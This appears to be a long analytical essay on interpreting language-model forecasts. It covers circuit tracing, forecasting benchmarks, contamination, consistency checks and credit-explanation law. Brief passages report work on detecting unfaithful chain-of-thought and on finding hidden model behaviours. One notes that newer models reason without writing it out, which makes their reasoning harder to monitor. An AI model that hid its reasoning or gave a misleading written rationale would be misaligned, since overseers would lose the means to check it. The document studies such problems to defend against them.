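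Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether one circuit means one mechanism. They scored circuits by

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything disabled) / (full model's score − score with everything disabled),

where the score is the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box, so the two tasks use different mechanisms. The researchers then mixed the two sets of questions and extracted a single circuit. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, and nothing in those scores would have warned a researcher that it combined two mechanisms.

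The same thing can happen within a task. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks, for example by changing the wording, and compared 136 pairs of variants. Each variant's circuit worked on the other in only 43 pairs. The circuit that Qwen2.5-7B used to find the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that question but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. A model may therefore process the same fact differently depending on whether the fact appears in the first news article or the last. Addition was more uniform. In every pair of addition variants, at least one variant's circuit worked on the other.

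A better test of an internal explanation is whether it can predict something we don't already know. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition with this aim. Entrants get a hard mathematics problem that a model has solved, and must judge from the model's internals whether it would still succeed on altered versions of the problem. In the organisers' trials with one model, a probe was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence while reasoning was right 69% of the time, with margins of error of 7.5 and 10 points. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the probe may have been hardly better than chance.

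### Tracing a news forecast

Suppose a model reads five 600-token articles about a strike, writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning and puts the probability of a settlement by Friday at 35%. We have the model's weights and want to trace the forecast.

An attribution graph covers one output token, so for a forecast of 35% we might start with "35". If the reasoning ended "so roughly 35%", the graph will probably show that the model copied the number from there. That correctly explains the token but explains almost nothing about how the model reached its forecast. For that, we would have to go back to where 35 first appeared, trace that token, find the earlier sentences it depended on, and trace those too. Pruning also removes some relevant information from each graph. If every step kept 80% of what mattered and the losses multiplied, five steps would keep only about 33%.

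Chance also affects the model's reasoning, since an early "however" might change its direction. A graph can show why "however" had a probability of 30%, but not why the software picked it on this run. We would need to trace many runs to explain why the model tends to answer about 35%.

Tracing every token of the reasoning would take 1,000 graphs. Labelling them by hand would take a researcher six months to a year, at one or two hours per graph. The automatic method would cost $600, at 60 cents per graph, or somewhat more because these graphs would be larger. Money is therefore no longer the main obstacle. But in tests by Patel and colleagues, the automatic method produced about eight groups for each dense graph, so we would have about 8,000 labelled groups to read for a single forecast.

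*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) traces only a few tokens in each sentence, chosen because the model was uncertain there and a different word would have changed what followed. It then calculates a score for how far the pattern of the circuits departs from the pattern of the written reasoning. On four sets of labelled examples, this detected unfaithful reasoning better than competing methods. A high score would be a reason to distrust the paragraphs about the strike, though it would not show what the model had relied on instead. Probing is another method that takes little compute but gives only a partial reading.

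Even a complete trace might not be an explanation anyone could use. Suppose a regression has 3,000 inputs, each adding about a hundredth of a percentage point to a forecast of 30%. We can inspect every input, but we can't give a short and accurate account of why the forecast is 30%. A language model's forecast about a strike may be like this, built from thousands of slight associations with unions, deadlines and the tone of official statements. We could summarise them by saying that the union's statement added eight points, but it would be much easier to get that figure by deleting the statement from the prompt and rerunning the model.

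Most users can't do any of this, because the models they use are closed. The tracing software that Anthropic released in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) works on models with public weights. Anthropic's customers can't trace Claude, although Anthropic can. Studying an open model instead is a poor substitute. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) argues that the field has no clear principles for deciding when a mechanism in one model will also exist in another. Trott compared small models that differed only in their random starting weights. Attention units that look back at the previous word appeared at about the same point in training, but their positions in the models varied more. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), by testingthewaters, points out that nobody outside the companies knows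 whether the neuron results apply to models whose designs are secret.

### What should interpretability aim for?

Researchers disagree about whether better tools will close these gaps, and partly about whether closing them is the right goal. *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that outsiders are right to be concerned that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". He argued in the essay that models might become extremely powerful before anyone could inspect them properly. He hoped that by 2027 interpretability would reliably detect most problems in a model, much as a brain scan detects disease.

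Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott took the opposite view a month later in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that large models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, and that such systems rarely reduce to a mechanism simple enough for a person to grasp. They thought years of work on neurons and circuits had produced little of practical use. They preferred to work top-down, studying and adjusting broad patterns of activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty, without explaining every part of the model.

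Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind ended up between these positions. They had previously hoped to reverse-engineer models in detail, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) instead proposed choosing a concrete safety problem, trying the simplest method first, and judging interpretability by whether it helps solve the problem.

All three essays predate the neuron results of 2026, which count against Hendrycks and Hiscott on one point, because the parts of a model turned out to be more readable than the field's earlier failures suggested. But their main argument was about the model as a whole, and the fact that larger models need more neurons for each token supports it. Amodei's goal is also easier to reach than a full account of a forecast. A tool might detect that a model is deceiving its users without explaining how the model arrived at a forecast of 35%.

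The practical tests so far fit the pragmatic view best. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that developers had hidden in a model. Neurons could similarly be used to check a forecast for one specific fault, such as a patient's race raising her predicted kidney function. A developer could look for neurons through which race affects the estimate and switch them off to see whether the estimate changes, without explaining the rest of the forecast.

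## Can a record of accuracy stand in for an explanation?

Nobody can yet trace a real forecast in full, so people who want to use one have to rely on how earlier forecasts turned out. Suppose a hospital finds that a model's heart-risk forecasts have been well calibrated. People have long disagreed about whether this is enough to justify using its forecast for the next patient, and the disagreement began with other kinds of opaque model.

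### Medicines and simple rules

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London defended relying on records of accuracy by comparing opaque models with medicines. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and nobody is sure why lithium steadies patients' moods. Doctors were still right to use both, because the drugs worked. London also pointed out that medicine has a long history of convincing explanations for treatments that turned out to be useless. A hospital that insists on an explanation might get a less accurate method and a false sense of understanding.

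Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma reached a similar conclusion in 2021. They started from reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. Most people know little about how their eyes work, for example, but can justifiably believe what they see. For a medical model, the evidence of reliability would include tests, expert scrutiny and a history of successful use. Durán and Jongsma did not think a reliable forecast settles what the doctor should do.

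The comparison with medicines works less well for language models than for most other opaque methods. Every aspirin tablet contains the same compound, so a trial of one batch is evidence about the next. A language model's forecast can change with the names of the variables or the order of the examples in the prompt. A trial therefore covers one model with one prompt on one kind of patient. A reliabilist can fairly reply that this calls for more trials rather than an explanation, but a hospital would need many trials.

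The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, a prominent opponent of this view, argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can follow, such as a short scoring formula, instead of opaque models with explanations added afterwards. In one of Rudin's examples, three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use.

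In an interview with Scallan (2026), *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin says simple models do so well because data on loans, crime and health are noisy. Noise makes good models hard to tell apart, so many quite different models fit the data about equally well, and some of them are usually simple. Rudin calls this collection of good models the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

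Interpretable models can also become more accurate because people can correct them. Rudin once used an opaque model to find weak points in New York's power grid, but the model's suggestions made no sense. When Rudin switched to simple models, engineers could see what was wrong with the models and the data, and the simple models became more accurate than the opaque one.

These arguments are strongest when both models work from the same table of data. But a language model can also read a doctor's letter and use medical knowledge from its training. For heart risk, a language model can extract the risk factors from the letter, and the published formula can calculate the risk. In the European cardiology study, this worked better than asking the models for the risk directly. A doctor can also check each extracted value against the letter. Political forecasting has no accepted formula for combining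 the extracted facts, so the choice there may be between an opaque forecast and a less accurate one.

Neither side has reason to prefer an opaque model that is no more accurate than a simple one. They disagree about how often an opaque model is clearly better, and what to do when it is. So it matters how accurate language models' forecasts are and what they are compared with.

### Forecasts of events

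On news events, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best people. In *ForecastBench* (2024), which introduced the test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs, expert forecasters still beat the best language model. The test now scores forecasters on an index,

index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score),

with an adjustment for the difficulty of the questions. Perfect forecasts score 100 and always answering 50% scores 50.

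Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the typical superforecaster scored 68.9, the best AI system 68.8 and an ordinary person 62.8. Language models without special tuning scored just over 61. A forecaster could score 68.9 by giving a probability of 68.9% to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't, so even the best forecasters are far from certain about most questions.

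The forecasting site Metaculus runs the contest in which ten professionals narrowly beat the ten best bots in summer 2026. Wilson and Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* lists the bot team's scores since 2024. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
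| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes 0 |

These scores come from the best systems. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by about 12 points, so a hospital or a company can't assume that its chatbot predicts as well as the best systems do.

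Some of the accuracy may also come from other forecasters. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and the prompt may include the market's price, which is already a good forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, estimates that anyone who repeated the price shown would score 70.9 on these questions. The superforecasters scored 75.6, and the top AI system, from Cassi AI, scored 76.6. But 442 of the 527 entries did significantly worse than the price, and none was demonstrably better after a correction for the number of comparisons. The Institute's own models scored 68.1 when given the price and 51.5 without it, which is hardly better than always answering 50%.

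Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system predicted American interest-rate decisions no better than the market did. The system wrote in its rationale for one forecast that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's comparison made their forecasts in July 2024, largely working alone. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the matter, but the institute acknowledges that its comparison gets less reliable as the human forecasts age.

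If a system's accuracy depends on market prices, we can learn little from its record about how accurate it will be on questions that nobody bets on, such as whether a particular supplier will go bankrupt, or any question about our patient's heart. Explanations are therefore useful even if we care only about accuracy, because knowing where the accuracy came from helps us judge whether it will carry over to a new case.

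### Forecasts from tables

Language models do much worse when they have to learn a pattern from a table of numbers. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 whole tables in a single prompt. Some rows included a category, such as whether a tumour was malignant, and the model had to fill in the category for the others without tools. Claude averaged about 0.42 over 11 datasets, on a scale where 0 means always guessing the most common category and 1 means matching the best of eight standard methods.

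The researchers ruled out four common explanations. Moving the categories further apart helped Claude less than it helped the other methods. Neither rounding the numbers nor asking for fewer answers at a time made a difference. When the researchers hid the right answer in one of up to 60 columns, Claude found and copied it, so it could read the table.

The problem was the number of columns. Garnelo and Czarnecki replaced the original columns with random mixtures of them, which changes the number of columns but keeps much of the information. As the number grew, the standard methods did as well as before or better, and only Claude got worse. Beyond about 16 columns, it was usually no better than guessing the most common category. Claude also got worse when they spread two columns of artificial data over as many as 64, although the extra columns added no information.

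When the data had only two columns, Claude's predictions matched those of a Gaussian process on 91.6% of test points. With more columns, none of 252 versions of standard methods agreed with Claude on more than 64.8% of cases, so the researchers could not say what Claude was doing.

For tables like these, Rudin is right. With two columns, we could use the Gaussian process and know where its predictions came from, and with many columns, the standard methods are easier to explain and more accurate. Garnelo works for a company that develops specialised models for tables, but the comparison was with ordinary methods that anyone can run.

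A patient's record is different because its columns have names, so a model can use what it has learned about smoking and blood pressure. It can't do that with a random mixture of columns, which has no meaning. The ban on tools also matters in practice, because a current model with tools could write a program that fits a regression to the table, and the forecast would then come with the regression's explanation.

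### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a hospital tries a model on 300 patients and finds no serious errors. The model may still make a serious error in 1% of cases. If it does, and the errors are independent, the chance of seeing none in 300 cases is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049,

or about 5%. So the hospital can be reasonably confident that the error rate is below 1%, but not that it is much lower. In general, n cases without an error rule out rates above roughly 3/n, so it takes about 3,000 cases to rule out one error in a thousand.

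Checking a probability also takes many cases. If the true rate is p, the share of events among n independent cases has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For 100 forecasts of 70%, the standard deviation of the share of events that happen is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. Even with perfectly calibrated forecasts, that share will typically be a few points away from 70%, and about 6% of the time it will be 61% or lower, or 79% or higher.

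Our patient's forecast fell from 27% to 24% when the doctor deleted her cholesterol value. To learn which forecast is more accurate, the hospital would need outcomes from nearly 900 similar patients, enough to reduce the standard error to about 1.5 points. Large errors can be detected with far fewer patients, and a hundred would probably have been enough to show how far GPT-4 overestimated the risk of its high-risk group in the heart study.

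These calculations assume that the cases are independent. A hundred forecasts that all depend on whether one war ends are closer to one independent case than to a hundred. An average over many subjects can also hide large differences between them. GPT-4.1 was right on 66% of the questions that Karkar and Chopra asked without news, but its accuracy was 40% on finance and 88% on geopolitics.

A record of accuracy may also be a poor guide to a single patient's forecast, because forecasts that are well calibrated across a group may still fail to distinguish between the patients in it. An explanation might show that the model had not taken a patient's kidney disease into account. Results for the whole group would not show this, however many patients it included. To find the problem from outcomes, the hospital would have to think of checking patients with kidney disease separately, and have enough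 of them to measure the model's accuracy.

### When the model already has the answer

A prediction of ten-year risk takes ten years to check, and by then the hospital will no longer be using the same model. Researchers therefore usually test models on old cases whose outcomes are already known. The main danger is contamination, where the outcome was in the model's training data or appears in the prompt. The model may then repeat the known outcome, and its record will look excellent until it has to predict outcomes that haven't happened yet.

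Sebastian Bordt and colleagues showed in 2024 how to test whether a language model has memorized a table. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the beginning of a well-known public dataset and checked whether the models could continue it word for word. The models could do this for many datasets, and they also predicted better on datasets from their training data than on newer ones.

Garnelo and Czarnecki used a different test, removing every example of one category from the prompt and then asking Claude to classify only cases from that category. A method that learns purely from the prompt can't name a category that never appears there, and all eight standard methods scored zero. Claude recovered the missing category almost perfectly for two famous datasets, one on breast cancer and one on iris flowers. The researchers excluded contaminated datasets wherever recall could be mistaken for skill.

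This test may flag a clean dataset as contaminated, because a clever reader who has only seen cases labelled 0 might notice that the new ones look quite different and guess that they should be labelled 1. Discarding a clean dataset by mistake is still better than trusting a contaminated one.

Economic forecasts are especially easy to contaminate because so many people write about past figures. Alejandro Lopez-Lira and colleagues found in 2025 that language models could recall exact past values of series such as stock indices and unemployment. Telling the models to ignore anything after a certain date did not reliably stop them from using it. Removing names and dates didn't solve the problem either, since the models could often work out which company or period a text described. If a model forecasts the 2008 financial crisis from 2007 data, we can't tell how much of the forecast comes from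 skill and how much from memory.

The obvious remedy is to ask only about events after the model's training data ended. Daniel Paleka and colleagues warned in 2025 that this is harder than it sounds, because the stated end date may be wrong and a news search can return articles published after the date limit. Karkar and Chopra's search tool occasionally returned such articles, and they had to remove them.

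The choice of questions can also give away answers. Suppose a researcher in 2026 collects questions that already have an answer, including "Will the prime minister resign before 2030?" The answer must be yes, because a no would not be known until 2030. A model that has learned this pattern could score well on such questions without using any information about politics.

A few leaked answers can change a ranking. *AI forecasting in 2026*, an analysis of claims that AI had matched superforecasters, describes a test on past questions in which an AI system had a Brier score of 0.108 and the superforecasters 0.111 (lower is better). The system's developers found leaked information in 1.65% of the search results. If each forecast used ten results and the leaks were spread at random, about 15% of the forecasts would have included one. A forecaster who knows the answer scores close to 0, so leaking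 fewer than 3% of the answers would account for the 0.003 lead. Leaks could therefore explain the result, though this doesn't show that they do. The developers also made live forecasts on 64 markets, but acknowledged that these were too few to tell their system apart from the market.

The best protection is to collect forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, as ForecastBench and Metaculus do. This works well for questions that are settled within months. To test predictions of ten-year heart risk, the hospital can use old records that have never been public, though the model may still have read studies of the same patients.

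### When a good record stops applying

Even an uncontaminated record only shows how accurate a model was under past conditions. A model tested before a new treatment became common may overestimate everyone's risk afterwards, and it may have no way to detect the error. A regression has the same weakness, but someone reading its weights may see which ones the new treatment has made obsolete.

Rare cases are a problem because they may not appear in the record. If one patient in a thousand has a particular heart defect, there is a 74% chance that a trial of 300 patients will include nobody who has it. The model could be very bad at such cases and still make no errors in the trial.

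A new kind of question can have the same effect. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, and that the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. This matters to our patient, who may care less about her risk than about how much it would fall if she stopped smoking. Even a correct conditional forecast might not show this, because people who stop smoking may also differ in other ways from those who don't.

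A record of accuracy is hard to build for questions of cause, because nobody can observe the same patient both smoking and not smoking. The Institute is trying to get around this with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on to see what the decision caused. This is a sensible start, though success in a game would be only weak evidence of accuracy in medicine.

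Alexander's other example is progress in AI itself, which leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated year after year. In one miss Alexander cites, from the summer of 2026, these forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical questions, before the end of that year. One such miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, but repeated misses in the same direction suggest that a good general record doesn't carry over to this subject.

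The model can also change while its name stays the same. Cassi AI, for example, refined its forecasting system several times before it reached the top of ForecastBench. If a company updates a model without telling its users, a hospital may be relying on an earlier version's record. An update can make a model much less accurate. Llama-3-70B's error with LLM Processes more than doubled after training that only taught it to follow instructions.

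A hospital can partly protect itself by asking for a fixed version of the model and regularly rerunning a stored set of prompts. If the forecasts change more than they usually do between runs, the model has probably changed, and the hospital should test it again. But this won't help for long if the company withdraws the old version.

### Checks that need no outcome

We can spot some errors before the outcome is known. Suppose the model gives our patient a 27% chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Asked in a separate prompt, it gives a 65% chance of avoiding both over the same period. The two should add up to 100% but add up to 92%, so at least one is wrong.

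Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, used three checks of this kind on a GPT-5.1 system that searches for news:

- The probabilities of an event and its opposite must sum to 1.
- If exactly one of several outcomes must happen, their probabilities must sum to 1.
- If one event implies another, it can't be more likely. A candidate can't be more likely to win by 5 points than to win by 1.

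The system often gave inconsistent answers. On the first check, its average squared error was 0.047. If this is the squared gap between the sum of its probabilities and 1, the typical gap was about 22 percentage points. With several outcomes, the error was 0.224, so the typical gap would be about 47 points. The system answered each question separately, so nothing forced its answers to agree.

Making forecasts agree is easy, but it doesn't necessarily make them right. The simplest method is to change both numbers by the same amount. Adding 4 points to each of our patient's forecasts gives 31% and 69%. This lowers the pair's total squared error whichever outcome occurs. But if she stays healthy, the squared error of the forecast she asked about rises from 0.27² = 0.073 to 0.31² = 0.096. Forecasts of 50% for every event and its opposite also pass the first check perfectly, but they are useless.

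Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of correcting the forecasts. In the table, negative numbers mean that errors fell.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of the two sum rules |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained to reconcile the forecasts | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Smallest change that makes the forecasts agree | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model asked to reconcile them, without training | +4.0% | −100% |

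The untrained language model made the forecasts completely consistent but less accurate. The trained model was the most accurate because it had the reasoning behind each forecast and, presumably, could identify which one had the better evidence. When the researchers withheld the reasoning, its improvement in the Brier score shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. Written reasoning can therefore be useful evidence about a forecast even if it doesn't fully explain how the model reached it.

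A hospital could use similar checks straight away. The patient's five-year risk should not be higher than her ten-year risk, and her risk of a heart attack should not be higher than her risk of a heart attack or stroke. The hospital would have good reason not to rely on estimates that failed these checks. Passing would be only mildly reassuring, because a model that consistently reported double everyone's true risk could pass them all.

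### Predicting the model instead of explaining it

We want explanations partly because they help us anticipate what a model will do next. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) tried to get this benefit without an explanation by training a second model to predict the first one's behaviour.

They ran a small reasoning model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, ten times on each question. They then removed one part of the question at a time and ran each shortened version another ten times. From these runs, they measured how often the model repeated its answer and how much each part of the question affected that answer. Next, they trained a copy of OLMo to predict both measurements from the question, reasoning and answer of a single run. The reruns take a lot of computation, but they are needed only to train the predictor, which then reads each new run once.

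They repeated the main test with another model, Qwen3.5-2B, and compared the trained predictor with two much larger models that only read the same text. The scores are rank correlations, where 1 means the predictor put the cases in exactly the right order and 0 means its order was no better than random.

| Predictor | Which parts of the question matter | Whether the answer would be repeated |
|---|---|---|
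| Trained predictor | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.42 | 0.22 |

The trained predictor clearly outperformed the larger models, using less than a ten-thousandth of their estimated computation. Levy and colleagues conclude that reasoning text contains information about a model's behaviour that ordinary reading misses. Their results for OLMo support this for repeated answers, where leaving out the reasoning cut the correlation from 0.57 to 0.32. For the parts of the question that mattered, leaving out the reasoning made almost no difference (0.72 and 0.71), so the predictor must have learned nearly everything from the question and the answer.

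The method also depends heavily on training with similar questions. When the researchers tested the OLMo predictor on a kind of question it had not trained on, its correlation for repeated answers was between 0.005 and 0.24. Brief extra training raised this to between 0.19 and 0.54. The questions were about mathematics, logic and facts from Wikipedia, so nobody knows how well the method would work for medical risks.

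If the predictor did work, a hospital could use it to decide which forecasts need a closer look. After a single run, it might indicate that our patient's 27% would probably change on a rerun, or that the figure depended mainly on the referring doctor's guess. That would avoid dozens of reruns per patient, and the hospital could check the most important results by deleting the guess and running the model again. But the hospital would need a model with public weights, because the predictor starts out as a copy of the model it predicts.

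The predictor can't replace a record of the model's accuracy, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time can still be predicted correctly. The predictor also needs its own record of accuracy, since its workings are as hard to follow as those of the model it predicts. It may estimate that smoking had a large effect on the patient's 27% prediction, but she can't use that to dispute the prediction without knowing whether the effect should have been that large.

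## How can such forecasts be used where someone is owed reasons?

A patient can ask her doctor to explain a heart-risk forecast, but the quality of the answer depends mostly on the doctor. Someone refused a bank loan is in a stronger position, because European and American law both entitle her to reasons. Lending is therefore a good test of whether anyone can use a language model's forecasts and still explain the resulting decisions.

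### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to make fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone only in certain situations, such as with that person's explicit consent. The person can usually demand that a human review the result, and Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it, so a lender doesn't necessarily avoid these rules by having an employee sign the loan refusal.

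In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what "meaningful information" means. An Austrian phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). According to the court's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. The company must give any information it considers a trade secret to a court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much she may see.

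The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but these are still under negotiation, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires developers to give the businesses that use a system enough information to interpret its output. Article 86 lets people seriously affected by a decision ask the business to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The main high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly beforehand. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the new date for systems like these as 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it relies on the same list of systems, so it presumably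 has no practical effect before then. Medical software usually falls under the Act's rules for regulated products instead, which Article 86 doesn't cover, so our heart patient would gain little from it.

American law is older and more specific. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must state the main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. According to the official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored, and the lender can't leave out a factor that was a main reason. But it needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. If the lender uses a scoring formula, one way to choose the reasons, described in the commentary, is to find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average.

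These duties apply whatever method the lender uses. Separate guidance covers whether a bank's models are sound, but it gives applicants no rights. In April 2026 American regulators replaced their main guidance, which dated from 2011. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, covers testing both a model's assumptions and its results. However, it excludes generative AI as too new and fast-changing, and regulators won't criticise a bank for ignoring the guidance. In 2021 the FDIC and four other agencies asked for comments on banks' use of AI, and the regulators now plan another such request.

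Bank examiners have newer material. A framework by the OCC (2026) covers banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence", including in credit decisions, and has sections on human control, testing and audit records. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that an organisation of state regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, has published questions and risk levels for examiners.

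### Which explanations could satisfy these rules?

None of these rules deals specifically with language models' explanations, so how a court would treat them is partly guesswork.

A model's written reasoning is short and in plain language, as an explanation should be. But the EU court asked for the principles actually applied, and the American commentary calls for the factors actually considered. If a remark in the file lowered an applicant's score and the reasoning cites only her debts, the bank has given her a readable but wrong explanation. This problem may be getting worse. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

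A surrogate formula describes how a model typically responds, so it could help a bank under Article 13. It is less suitable for explaining a single refusal, because the formula's number for that applicant may differ from the number the bank used.

SHAP values come closer to meeting the American rule because they measure how much each factor moved the forecast from a baseline. The EU court suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result, which SHAP values don't quite show. As in the earlier smoking example, a factor's SHAP value can differ from the change in the forecast when that factor is removed. A bank can find out the effect of different data directly by changing the data and running the model again.

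This also takes less computation. When AlMarri and colleagues calculated SHAP values for loan applications with 21 inputs, each application took about 440 runs of the model. But both methods show only which data mattered, not the principle that connects the data to the score. It is unclear whether a court would accept a list of the data that mattered in place of that principle.

### Do explanations help people spot mistakes?

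The EU court wants explanations to help people challenge automated decisions, but explanations may instead discourage them. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, describes an experiment in which researchers in Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had used AI in a decision that went against them. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation.

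On a seven-point scale, participants' confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 in the group that learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 in the group that learned how it had reached its recommendation.

Discouraging appeals is harmful if the decision is wrong, and the researchers did not test whether participants could tell a right decision from a wrong one. The press release still presents the reduced intention to appeal as good news for the courts. A general account of how the AI worked reduced that intention nearly as much as an account of the recommendation itself, so what the explanation said seems to have mattered little. The researchers found that feeling respected accounted for 61–72% of the link between explanations and trust.

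Explanations don't reliably protect professionals from bad advice. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues had 457 American clinicians diagnose hospital patients, sometimes with help from an AI model. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 points if it came with an explanation. A deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points, or 9.1 points with an explanation. The explanations should have exposed the bias, but the difference between those two drops was small enough to be due to chance.

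Language models' explanations seem to have similar effects. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on the wrong answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

Explanations can help when they make an answer easy to check. In experiments that Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues published in 2023, people solved mazes with advice from an AI. On hard mazes, people followed wrong advice less often when explanations made the advice quick to check. Similarly, a loan officer can check a claim about an applicant's income in seconds if the explanation quotes the relevant line of the applicant's bank statement.

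Even a transparent formula can distract people. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found in 2021 that people who could see how a simple formula for apartment prices worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes than people who saw only its output. A bank would therefore do well to test its explanations by planting known errors in some cases and counting how many its staff catch.

### Using the language model for less

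A bank can also change what the language model does, so that less of the decision needs explaining.

| What the language model does | What the bank can explain | Main cost | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts facts for a formula | The facts and the formula | The formula ignores the rest of the text | Why the model recorded a fact as it did |
| Writes a formula or program | The code | The code can't interpret a letter | Why the model chose that code |
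| Provides replies to which someone fits a replacement formula | The formula | The formula copies the model's errors | Why the model gave those replies |
| Advises an employee, who decides | The employee's reasons | Staff time | How far the advice swayed the employee |

Barlier and Skrlj (2026) tested extraction on three tasks in *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction*. They asked GPT-5.4 to propose text features, about 90 at a time, each with a short list of possible values. For book reviews, one feature was how closely the reviewer had inspected the book, from a glance to a systematic inspection. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-nano, assigned each text a value for every feature, and a standard statistical method predicted the outcome from ten selected features plus ordinary data such as prices and dates. After each round, they gave GPT-5.4 pairs of cases that the predictor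 had ranked in the wrong order and asked for features that would separate them.

The table shows how well the predictor ranked cases, measured by AUROC. The last column adds word statistics and text embeddings, which are hard or impossible for people to interpret.

| Task | Ordinary data only | With ten extracted features | With all text information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a Kickstarter project succeed? | 0.744 | 0.764 | 0.769 |
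| Will readers find a book review helpful? | 0.761 | 0.837 | 0.851 |
| Is a programming question of high quality? | 0.854 | 0.932 | 0.970 |

The readable features alone provided 67% to 84% of the improvement that came from using the text. The loss was greatest for the programming questions, which were long and full of code. The researchers did not report how well a language model would have done if asked directly for the answer.

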